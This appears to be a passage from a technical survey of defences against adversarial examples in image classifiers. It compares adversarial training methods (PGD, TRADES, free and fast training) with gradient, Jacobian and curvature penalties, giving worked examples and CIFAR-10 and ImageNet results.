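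Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient at any perturbation that maximizes the loss lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample and proposes a corrected update, which raised robustness faster than PGD training early in the paper's CIFAR-10 runs. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the standard update is therefore mostly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

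### TRADES

PGD training has no separate setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES to provide one. They divide the images that an attacker can get mislabelled into two groups. The classifier already gets some of them wrong without an attack. It gets the others right, but they lie so close to a decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can push them across. TRADES has a term for each group:

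$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second rewards predictions that stay the same under attack, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.

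Suppose the clean image gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first class correct, and the attack changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The clean loss is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.21. The total is 0.57 with $\beta = 1$, mostly from the clean loss, and rises to 1.61 with $\beta = 6$, mostly from the divergence.

The trainer approximates the maximum with PGD. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to the image before starting the attack.

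The second term does not need the correct label, so it can also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) extends TRADES in this way, using a normally trained network to provide the missing labels for the first term.

On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255), raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.7% to 50.6%. Going from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

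Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes of $\beta$ with an artificial problem in which the images are points on a line and the correct label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A very small $\beta$ leads to a perfectly accurate classifier with no robustness, because every point is within $\epsilon$ of a strip with the other label. A very large $\beta$ leads to a classifier that gives every point the same label, so it is right half the time and no attack changes its answer. The example proves that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but only where correct labels change within the attack budget, which the benchmark budgets are meant to rule out.

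With a wider network and $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. TRADES is also more accurate under AutoAttack, at 53.1% on the RobustBench leaderboard compared with 44.0% for PGD training. The new loss may not account for all of the improvement, since Zhang and colleagues also used ten attack steps instead of seven and trained for about half as many epochs.

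### Free training

Seven attack steps per update make PGD training slow. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues removed nearly all of the extra computation in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) by taking the weight gradient and the input gradient from the same backward pass. After each pass, their "free" training updates the weights with the weight gradient, moves the perturbation by $\epsilon$ along the sign of the input gradient, and clips the perturbation to the budget.

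One such pass would give each image only a one-step attack, so the trainer repeats each batch $m$ times to build up the perturbation and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of passes the same. The perturbation is always slightly out of date because the weights have changed since the trainer computed its gradient. Each new batch starts from the previous batch's perturbation, even though it was made for different images.

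With $m = 8$, free training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. The free network had 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under PGD-20, while the PGD-7 network had 87.3% and 45.8%. Reducing the number of repeats to $m = 2$ raised the free network's clean accuracy to 91.5% but lowered its accuracy under PGD-20 to 33.9%.

The small lead over PGD-7 disappears under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 41.5% for free training, 2.6 points below Mądry and colleagues' network.

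Free training also fell behind on ImageNet. At 4/255, a 50-layer network reached 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100 after 3,016 minutes of free training. The same network trained on a two-step PGD attack took 10,435 minutes but reached 36.3% and had higher clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues note that a 152-layer network closes most of this gap with free training. But that network takes about 2.4 times as long to train, which uses up more than half the time saved.

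### Fast training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) asked why free training works when training on FGSM images had long seemed useless, even though both take steps of size $\epsilon$. One possible reason is that some perturbations fool a network on many different images, which is the reason *SORA* (2026) gives for reusing old perturbations. Wong and colleagues suspected instead that all that mattered was starting from a nonzero perturbation.

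They tested this on CIFAR-10 using a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. FGSM training reached 0.0% robust accuracy when it started from the clean image, 42.4% when it started from the previous batch's perturbation, and 44.0% when it started from a random point. Random starts did at least as well as old perturbations, so their explanation looks right.

Wong and colleagues' "fast" training draws a random point in the budget, takes one gradient-sign step of size $1.25\epsilon$ and clips the result. It needs two backward passes per update, because the attack has to finish before the trainer can compute the weight gradient. They also borrowed two techniques from competitions to speed up ordinary training: a learning rate that rises from zero and falls back over the run, and lower-precision arithmetic. They then measured how long each method took to reach about 45% accuracy under PGD.

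| Method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original settings | 205 | 4,966 |
| Free, original settings | 205 | 674 |
| PGD-7, with both techniques | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, with both techniques | 80 | 17.4 |
| Fast, with both techniques | 15 | 6.3 |

Most of the speedup came from the two techniques and a smaller network, which together made PGD-7 about 280 times faster. Replacing the seven attack steps with one made training a further 2.8 times faster.

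Wong and colleagues concluded that fast training is as effective as PGD training. It matches the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but not the best PGD result in Wong and colleagues' own experiments. In longer runs with the same techniques, PGD-7 reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while fast training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

On ImageNet with perturbations of up to 2/255, fast training took 12 hours and free training took 52, and both reached about 43% accuracy under PGD. Clean accuracy was 60.9% for fast training and 64.4% for free training. At 4/255, fast training was five points lower in clean accuracy and one point lower in robust accuracy.

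Fast training uses a weak one-step attack, so it might merely hide adversarial examples from PGD. Wong and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using networks small enough for exact verification. At a budget of 0.1, the verifier certified 96.8% of test images for the fast-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The robustness was therefore real at that budget, but both networks had been trained at 0.3, where verification would have taken too long.

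### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely. In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a random start followed by a step of $2\epsilon$ instead of $1.25\epsilon$ gave a network with 86.1% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under PGD. In this failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training images.

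Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, and FGSM accuracy hides it. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM images and 0.0% of PGD images. A network can be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones because the attacker needs the correct label to compute the input gradient. The perturbation can therefore carry information about the label, which the network learns to use. Researchers call this label leaking.

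Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Plain FGSM moves each pixel value by the full budget, and a step of $2\epsilon$ has the same effect because it reaches or passes the edge of the budget from any starting point. On the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 10, a perturbation that starts at $-5$ and moves up stops at 5, while one that starts at 3 would reach 13 and is clipped to 8. About five in eight values end at the edge and the rest fall short. The network therefore trains on perturbations of intermediate size, so it cannot do well just by lowering the loss at the corners of the budget while leaving it high in between.

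This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs also affect the risk of collapse. As a safeguard, they periodically run PGD on a few training images and stop training when accuracy drops. Stopping early only partly rescued the failed runs, which reached robust accuracies of 39% and 40% and clean accuracies of about 71%. Gradient-alignment penalties, which belong with the curvature methods, are designed to prevent the collapse. *SORA* still includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to test whether newer methods can avoid collapse.

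### Robust overfitting and its remedies

PGD training avoids this sudden collapse but can still overfit gradually. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes how robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Running PGD on training images would not detect this decline, so the simplest remedy is to attack held-out images at intervals and keep the weights that did best on them.

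Weight averaging is another inexpensive remedy. Alongside the weights $\theta$, the trainer keeps a running average,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta,$$

with $\tau$ slightly below 1, and uses $\bar\theta$ for the final classifier. This smooths out the fluctuations of individual updates.

Larger networks also help, because a robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary away from the whole region around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks gave every image the same label under PGD training, although ordinary training worked on the same networks.

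The most direct way to reduce overfitting is to train on more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and recent work adds millions of synthetic ones generated by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps.

Comparing pairs of models from the same paper on RobustBench gives a rough idea of how much each remedy contributes. A name such as WideResNet-70-16 means a residual network with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width.

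| Change | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging, on a WideResNet-34 variant | 90.6 → 91.2 | 61.6 → 62.5 |
| 18-layer network to WideResNet-70-16, both with 100 million synthetic images | 87.4 → 88.7 | 58.6 → 66.1 |
| Additional training images, on WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3 → 91.1 | 57.2 → 65.9 |

Weight averaging raised robust accuracy by only one point here, though a single pair is weak evidence of its effect in other recipes. The larger network and the additional images each added seven to nine points. All three changes also raised clean accuracy.

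The quality of synthetic images seems to matter more than their number. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 100 million synthetic images and reached 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 67.3% with the same architecture and 20 million images. The training recipes may differ in other ways, so the better images may not account for the whole gain.

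### Current leaderboard standings

In the 2 April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 is still a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best model trained without synthetic or other extra data, a WideResNet-34-20, has 58.09% accuracy under AutoAttack.

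*MeanSparse* (2024) inserts an extra operation into the same WideResNet-94-16 after training, and the resulting model has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than the leader's. An attack adapted to that operation lowers the figure to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the model second. *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack score and calls it the most robust model. RobustBench's order is the better guide because the adapted attack gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. According to *VanillaBench*, the CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so newer models outside the leaderboard may do better.

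*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ImageNet at 4/255 from four strong models trained with PGD-3. The best is Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million weights, which reaches 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network of about the same size, reaches 78.8% and 60.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points because it comes from a random sample of 1,000 images, so the results do not clearly separate the two networks. Both networks' results are close to the top of the range that *VanillaBench* reports for ImageNet.

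Three attack steps were enough for these results, but training was far heavier than in the early recipes, with 300 epochs and strong data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). A ResNet-101 in the same comparison, also trained on PGD-3 but with a shorter schedule and less than a quarter as many weights as Swin-L, reached only 42.2% under AutoAttack.

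## Penalizing the input gradient: the algorithm and its early tests

Gradient regularization needs no attack during training. With $g$ again standing for the input gradient, a typical training loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \|g\|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The difficulty is computational. The penalty contains a derivative, and training has to differentiate it again to update the weights.

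### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun proposed this penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, not to resist attacks, and named the procedure double backpropagation. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) write in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that researchers have since rediscovered the idea several times, most often as a defence against adversarial examples.

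One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the image forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels to get $g$, and keep a record of every operation on the way.
3. Compute $\lambda\|g\|_2^2$ and add it to the loss.
4. Differentiate this total with respect to the weights, working backward through the operations of step 2 and then those of step 1.

Step 4 involves second derivatives. For a single weight $\theta_k$, the chain rule gives

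$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_k}\|g\|_2^2 = 2\sum_i g_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_k\, \partial x_i}.$$

Each second derivative in the sum is the rate at which the gradient at one pixel value changes with one weight. A network with 10 million weights and 3,072 inputs has about 31 billion of these derivatives. Step 4 uses a single extra backward pass to compute the sum for every weight, without computing each derivative separately.

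The extra pass has to track two effects of a weight on the input gradient, which a classifier with one input and one weight can illustrate. Let $x = 0.5$ and $w = 2$, with a positive score correct, so that the margin is 1. Under the logistic loss, the wrong class has probability $s = 0.269$, and the input gradient is $g = -ws = -0.538$. If $s$ stayed fixed, raising $w$ would increase $|g|$ by 0.269 per unit of $w$. But raising $w$ also makes the classifier more confident, which lowers $s$ and reduces $|g|$ by 0.197 per unit. The net increase is 0.072 per unit, so a program that ignored the change in $s$ would overstate it almost fourfold.

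Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the procedure as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the forward pass to the backward pass. He counts the computationally heavy operations, the multiplications by a layer's weights. For each image, a network with $L$ layers needs $2L - 1$ of them in ordinary training and $4L - 1$ in double backpropagation, or 67 and 135 when $L = 34$. By the same count, PGD-7 training would need $16L - 1$, or 543, because each of the seven attack steps takes another forward and backward pass.

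The last part of step 4 also uses the second derivative of each activation function. For a ReLU this is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The penalty still has a useful weight gradient in a ReLU network, because $g$ depends directly on the weights that the backward pass multiplies by. However, $g$ jumps when a unit switches on or off, and the weight gradient does not account for these jumps. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch smooths them out, and illustrates this with a tiny network fitted to a sine curve. Later ImageNet work replaced ReLUs with smooth activations.

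Another objection is that training makes the gradient small only at the training images, and the loss could still change sharply everywhere else. Varga and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent did not find such solutions in their experiments, and that the penalty improved clean accuracy, especially with little training data. Clean accuracy is a weak test of this objection, since an attacker looks for the points where the gradient is large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found larger gradients on test images, which suggests that the objection has some merit.

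### Penalties on the loss gradient and on the Jacobian

A trainer can penalize the gradient of the loss or the Jacobian $J$ of the logits. For the cross-entropy, the two are related by

$$g = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)\, \nabla_x z_i,$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss gradient is therefore a single weighted combination of the rows of $J$. It can be small because the rows are small, because they cancel, or because the classifier is so confident that every $p_i - t_i$ is close to zero.

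The penalty on the gradient of the confidence is the easiest of these to lower without improving robustness, since scaling up the weights of a linear classifier can be enough. The same scaling would raise a penalty on the Jacobian.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalize the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian,

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|\nabla_x z_i\|_2^2}.$$

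They justify it with an estimate of the distance to the nearest decision boundary. To first order, the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the label has length

$$d^* = \min_{i \ne y} \frac{|z_y - z_i|}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F}\,\min_{i \ne y}|z_y - z_i|.$$

In the earlier example with logits $2$, $1+v$ and $-2.5v$, the loss gradient was only 0.02 because the effects on two classes nearly cancelled. The Jacobian norm is 2.69 and the smallest logit gap is 1, so the bound is 0.26. The label changes at $v = -0.8$, so the bound is loose, but it does not make the image look safe as the small loss gradient does.

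The Jacobian penalty has the opposite weakness, in that training can lower it by scaling down all the logits. Cross-entropy falls as the logit gaps grow, which counteracts this shrinking, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two terms.

Jakubovitz and Giryes apply their penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, so it can be used on existing networks. On MNIST it reduced the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.03. Adversarial training left the norm on clean images at 0.14 but prevented the increase on attacked images that occurred in the undefended network. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Jakubovitz and Giryes report better results than adversarial training and the loss-gradient penalty against FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated boundary. Against JSMA, which alters a few pixels at a time, their method was only competitive.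 They did not test it against PGD, and their adversarial training was the early kind that adds attacked images to the training set, so their results are little guide to how the method compares with the PGD-trained networks that later dominated.

An exact Jacobian penalty also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate backward pass for every class. Etmann found a way to reduce this computation by about a third in ReLU networks. With 34 layers and ten classes, his method needs 747 operations instead of 1,044, which is still several times as many as the loss-gradient penalty needs. Neither version is practical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

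In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) avoid the dependence on the number of classes by sampling a random unit vector $v$ in the space of logits and backpropagating $\sum_i v_i z_i$ to the pixels. The squared length of the result, multiplied by the number of classes, equals $\|J\|_F^2$ on average. One random vector per image gives a noisy estimate, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. A network trained this way on batches of 100 MNIST images had nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as one trained with the exact penalty.

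The penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long on MNIST, and about twice as long for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. The sampling trick works because the squared Frobenius norm is a sum of squares, which is why Hoffman and colleagues prefer it to the $\ell_1$ norm.

The natural choice for penalizing the loss gradient is the dual of the attack's norm, and a mismatch can matter a great deal. For example, two gradients on a CIFAR-10 image can both have $\ell_2$ length 1, with one concentrated on a single value and the other spread evenly over all 3,072. An $\ell_2$ penalty is the same for both, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and about 55, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker gains about 55 times as much from the second. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks showed no such extremes.

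### Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran an influential early test of double backpropagation as a defence. They used the squared $\ell_2$ penalty on three datasets of small images: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs, which they converted to greyscale). The classifier had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer.

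They compared gradient regularization with an undefended network, defensive distillation (a defence that turned out to hide its gradients) and FGSM training at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The main attacks were FGSM and a targeted version of it. They ran each attack against every network and tested all the networks on the resulting images. This separates white-box attacks from transferred ones, in which the attacker makes the images with a different network.

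Gradient regularization did best on transferred attacks. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget used in training, but the gradient penalty was generally better at larger ones. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because Ross and Doshi-Velez chose $\lambda$ for its accuracy on transferred FGSM images, among settings that kept at least 97% of normal validation accuracy.

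The white-box results were less encouraging. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that the regularized networks seemed vulnerable to attacks made with their own gradients. They noted that these images fooled all the other networks equally well, and suggested that the attack was changing what the images showed. If so, the original labels of some images would no longer be correct, and those images would not be adversarial examples in the usual sense.

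To test this, they showed 11 people images that had fooled an undefended, a distilled or a gradient-regularized network. On SVHN, participants found 81.5% of the regularized network's mistakes reasonable, compared with 63.3% for the undefended one. On MNIST the figures were 41.8% and 26.0%, so participants still found most of the regularized network's mistakes unreasonable. The differences between the regularized and undefended networks had p-values of 0.08 and 0.07, which is weak evidence, and the study was small. The study did not include adversarially trained networks, which might have shown the same effect.

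Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that gradient regularization improves robustness at least as much as adversarial training. Their evidence supports this only for FGSM training and mainly for transferred attacks. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified every PGD image, so a defence could match FGSM training and still fail against stronger attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez's finding that the two defences combine well is more useful. On SVHN, a network trained with both was the most robust to white-box attacks and to ordinary transferred ones, although images made with a gradient-regularized network still fooled it.

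Each training batch took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty, close to Etmann's count, and nearly three times as long with FGSM training. But strongly regularized networks needed more batches to reach high clean accuracy, which reduces the penalty's advantage in total training time.

### Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty

Finlay and Oberman found double backpropagation too slow for large networks and replaced the exact gradient with a finite difference. The slope of a function in some direction is roughly the change in its value over a short step, divided by the length of the step. Let $d = g / \|g\|_2$ be the input gradient scaled to unit length. For a small step $h$,

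$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(\theta, x + hd, y) - L(\theta, x, y)}{h}\right)^2.$$

The trainer first backpropagates to the pixels to find $d$, then treats $d$ as a constant. It computes the loss at $x$ and at $x + hd$ and differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. Both losses are ordinary functions of the weights, so this takes only standard backpropagation.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Finlay and Oberman use the direction $d = \operatorname{sign}(g)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of inputs. The slope in this direction is $\|g\|_1/\sqrt{N}$, so the formula gives the squared $\ell_1$ norm divided by $N$. Changing $\lambda$ can compensate for the factor of $1/N$, but the same $\lambda$ may give penalties of different strength in the exact and approximate versions.

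The approximation error is useful because it makes the penalty depend on curvature as well as slope. The earlier curved loss, $0.1 + 0.5v + 200v^2$, has a slope of 0.5 at the clean image, so the exact squared penalty is 0.25. With $h = 0.1$, the loss rises from 0.1 to 2.15 over the step, which gives an estimated slope of 20.5 and a penalty of 420. If training flattened the slope at $v = 0$, the exact penalty would be zero, but the finite-difference penalty would still be 400 and would fall further only if training also reduced the squared term.

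In general, the error in the estimated slope is at most $\omega(h)/h$, where $\omega$ is the error of the linear approximation that also appears in Finlay and Oberman's robustness bound. Minimizing the finite-difference penalty therefore tends to keep this error small too. This effect is limited because the penalty measures the change in loss in only one direction, and only out to a distance $h$. With the $\ell_\infty$ direction and $h = 0.1$, each value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by about 0.46/255, a small fraction of the usual perturbation budget. The method resembles one-step adversarial training with a very small step, except that it penalizes the square of the rise in loss.

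### Results on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman trained a 34-layer ResNeXt, a type of residual network, on a single graphics card. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the closest adversarial example found for each image. This evaluation is much stronger than the earlier FGSM tests. The table gives their error rates for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, in percent. The penalty is the squared $\ell_1$ norm with $\lambda = 1$.

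| Training method | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.06 |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.82 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.10 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 19.94 | 34.09 | 61.48 | 2.04 |
| Gradient penalty, exact | 12.62 | 33.95 | 80.37 | 9.89 |
| Gradient penalty, finite differences | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.15 |

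Finlay and Oberman's figures do not support their description of gradient regularization as competitive with adversarial training, with a gap in robustness of about five percentage points at both budgets. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained network has an error of 46.02% and the best regularized one 58.69%, a gap of nearly 13 points. At 2/255 the gap is under two points, which could be chance in a sample of 1,000 images. The gap is about five points only at 8/255, in the comparison with the network trained on attacks of 2/255.

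The regularized network is less robust than the network trained at 8/255, but its clean error is much lower, 9.02% against 16.33%, and it trained in less than half the time. However, PGD training at the smaller budget of 2/255 gave a lower error than the penalty in all three columns, so the penalty's measured advantage over PGD training is mostly speed. Free training was faster still, at about two hours, but this version of it was less robust and much less accurate on clean images.

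The exact penalty did far worse than the finite-difference version. Its error at 8/255 was 80.37%, its clean error was higher, and it took almost twice as long. Most of the finite-difference version's robustness seems to come from something the exact penalty lacks, and the restraint on curvature is the obvious candidate. Finlay and Oberman's comparison of step sizes partly fits this explanation.

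| Step $h$ | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 39.68 | 50.95 | 84.20 |
| 0.001 | 25.84 | 38.81 | 78.65 |
| 0.01 | 14.47 | 26.54 | 69.91 |
| 0.1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 |
| 1 | 5.51 | 45.93 | 83.86 |

Robustness improves as the step grows to 0.1, which is expected if a longer step limits curvature over a greater distance. It drops sharply at a step of 1, perhaps because the network learns to keep the loss low at the displaced image while leaving it high in between, as in FGSM training. The results for the smallest steps are harder to explain, because these steps should reproduce the exact penalty, yet the clean error at 0.0001 is 39.68% instead of 12.62%. Rounding errors could contribute, since the method subtracts two nearly equal losses and divides by a tiny number. The difference in scale between the two penalties may also matter.

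The results are also sensitive to this setting. The 2019 version of the paper gives the step as 0.01, but the 2021 journal version reports the same main results with a step of 0.1. With a step of 0.01, the error at 8/255 should be about 70%, not 59%.

Finlay and Oberman's heuristic robustness bound offers little extra support. For the regularized network at 8/255, it gives a maximum error of 55.30%, which is lower than the 58.69% error the attacks produced.

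### Results for $\ell_2$ attacks and ImageNet

For $\ell_2$ attacks, Finlay and Oberman report the average length of the smallest adversarial perturbation they found. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.12 for the undefended network, 0.74 for PGD-7 training at 8/255, and 0.81 for the finite-difference version of the squared $\ell_2$ penalty with $\lambda = 1$. The regularized network was the most robust by this measure and took less than half as long to train as the PGD-7 network.

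However, the adversarial training used $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the penalty was matched to $\ell_2$. The regularized network also had a clean error of 20.31%, four points higher than the PGD-trained one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its clean error fell to 8.03% and its average distance to 0.63, both slightly worse than the 6.17% and 0.66 from PGD-7 training at 2/255. A fair test would need PGD training on $\ell_2$ attacks. Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget would also be easier to compare with other work than an average distance.

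The exact $\ell_2$ penalty had little effect. With $\lambda = 1$, the average distance was 0.15 and the clean error 4.35%, almost the same as without a defence. Finlay and Oberman also measured the gradient of the gap between the highest wrong output and the correct one. The average length of this gradient was 3.05 in the undefended network, 2.75 with the exact penalty and 0.35 with finite differences. The exact penalty acts on the cross-entropy gradient, which is already tiny wherever the network is confident, so it may have had little left to reduce. PGD-7 training at 8/255 reduced the average length to 0.40 without penalizing any gradient.

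Randomized smoothing provides a separate check. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the predictions, and the resulting voting classifier can be certified. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the certified error was 63% with the regularized network and 92% with the undefended one. Methods designed for smoothing reached 57% and 43%. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the network on its own, but the lower error suggests that the penalty did more than obstruct the attacks.

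Finlay and Oberman trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with the squared $\ell_2$ penalty. They report top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The usual top-1 error rates must be at least as high.

| Penalty strength | Clean top-5 error | Top-5 error at 2/255 | Top-5 error at 8/255 | Hours on four graphics cards |
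|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.94 | 90.21 | 98.94 | 20.30 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 7.66 | 70.56 | 97.53 | 32.60 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 10.26 | 52.79 | 95.93 | 33.87 |

The stronger penalty substantially lowered the error at 2/255 and modestly reduced clean accuracy. At 8/255, twice the usual ImageNet budget, the network still failed on 95.93% of images. The average $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.55 to 1.75. Training took 61 to 67% longer than for the undefended network, more than the 50% that Finlay and Oberman state.

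These results showed that training with a gradient penalty was feasible at ImageNet scale on modest hardware. Finlay and Oberman could not show that it matched adversarial training on ImageNet, because they judged multi-step adversarial training too slow to run and had no adversarially trained network to compare with.

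## Penalizing curvature around each image

Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty limits curvature only because its step is long, but other methods limit it directly. A small gradient at the clean image doesn't prevent the loss from rising sharply nearby. In the earlier example, where the loss is $0.1 + 0.5v + 200v^2$, the gradient grows from 0.5 at the clean image to 40.5 at $v = 0.1$.

### The curvature theorem

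For a whole image, the Hessian $H$ of the loss is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th entry of the input gradient changes with the $j$-th pixel value. The loss bends upward most sharply along the unit eigenvector $u$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\nu$, which is the curvature in that direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, use these quantities to bound the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier. They consider two classes and assume that the loss near the image is quadratic:

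$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The classifier makes a mistake once the loss reaches a threshold $t$, which is $\log 2$ for the log loss. Let $c = t - L(x)$ be the increase the attacker needs, and let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation, in the $\ell_2$ norm, that achieves it. A loss that starts with slope $s$ and bends upward with curvature $\nu$ has risen by $c$ at the distance

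$$R(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c} - s}{\nu}.$$

In this notation, the theorem states that, for positive $\nu$ and $c$,

$$R\big(\|g\|\big) \le \|r^*\| \le R\big(|g^\top u|\big).$$

A perturbation of length $r$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|r + \nu r^2/2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $r$ proves the lower bound. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along $u$ or $-u$, whichever raises the loss more. This raises the loss by $|g^\top u|r + \nu r^2/2$, and the same calculation gives the length at which the attack succeeds.

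Take $\|g\| = 1$, $c = 1$, $|g^\top u| = 0.5$ and $\nu = 4$. The lower bound is $(\sqrt{9} - 1)/4 = 0.5$, and the upper bound is $(\sqrt{8.25} - 0.5)/4 \approx 0.59$. Changing only the curvature gives:

| Largest curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound on $\|r^*\|$ | Upper bound on $\|r^*\|$ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

At a curvature of 40, a gradient penalty can barely increase the distance an attacker must move to succeed. Even if it reduced the gradient to zero, the attacker could still succeed by moving a distance of $\sqrt{2c/\nu} \approx 0.22$ along $u$. Lowering the curvature to 4 without changing the gradient would more than double the distance.

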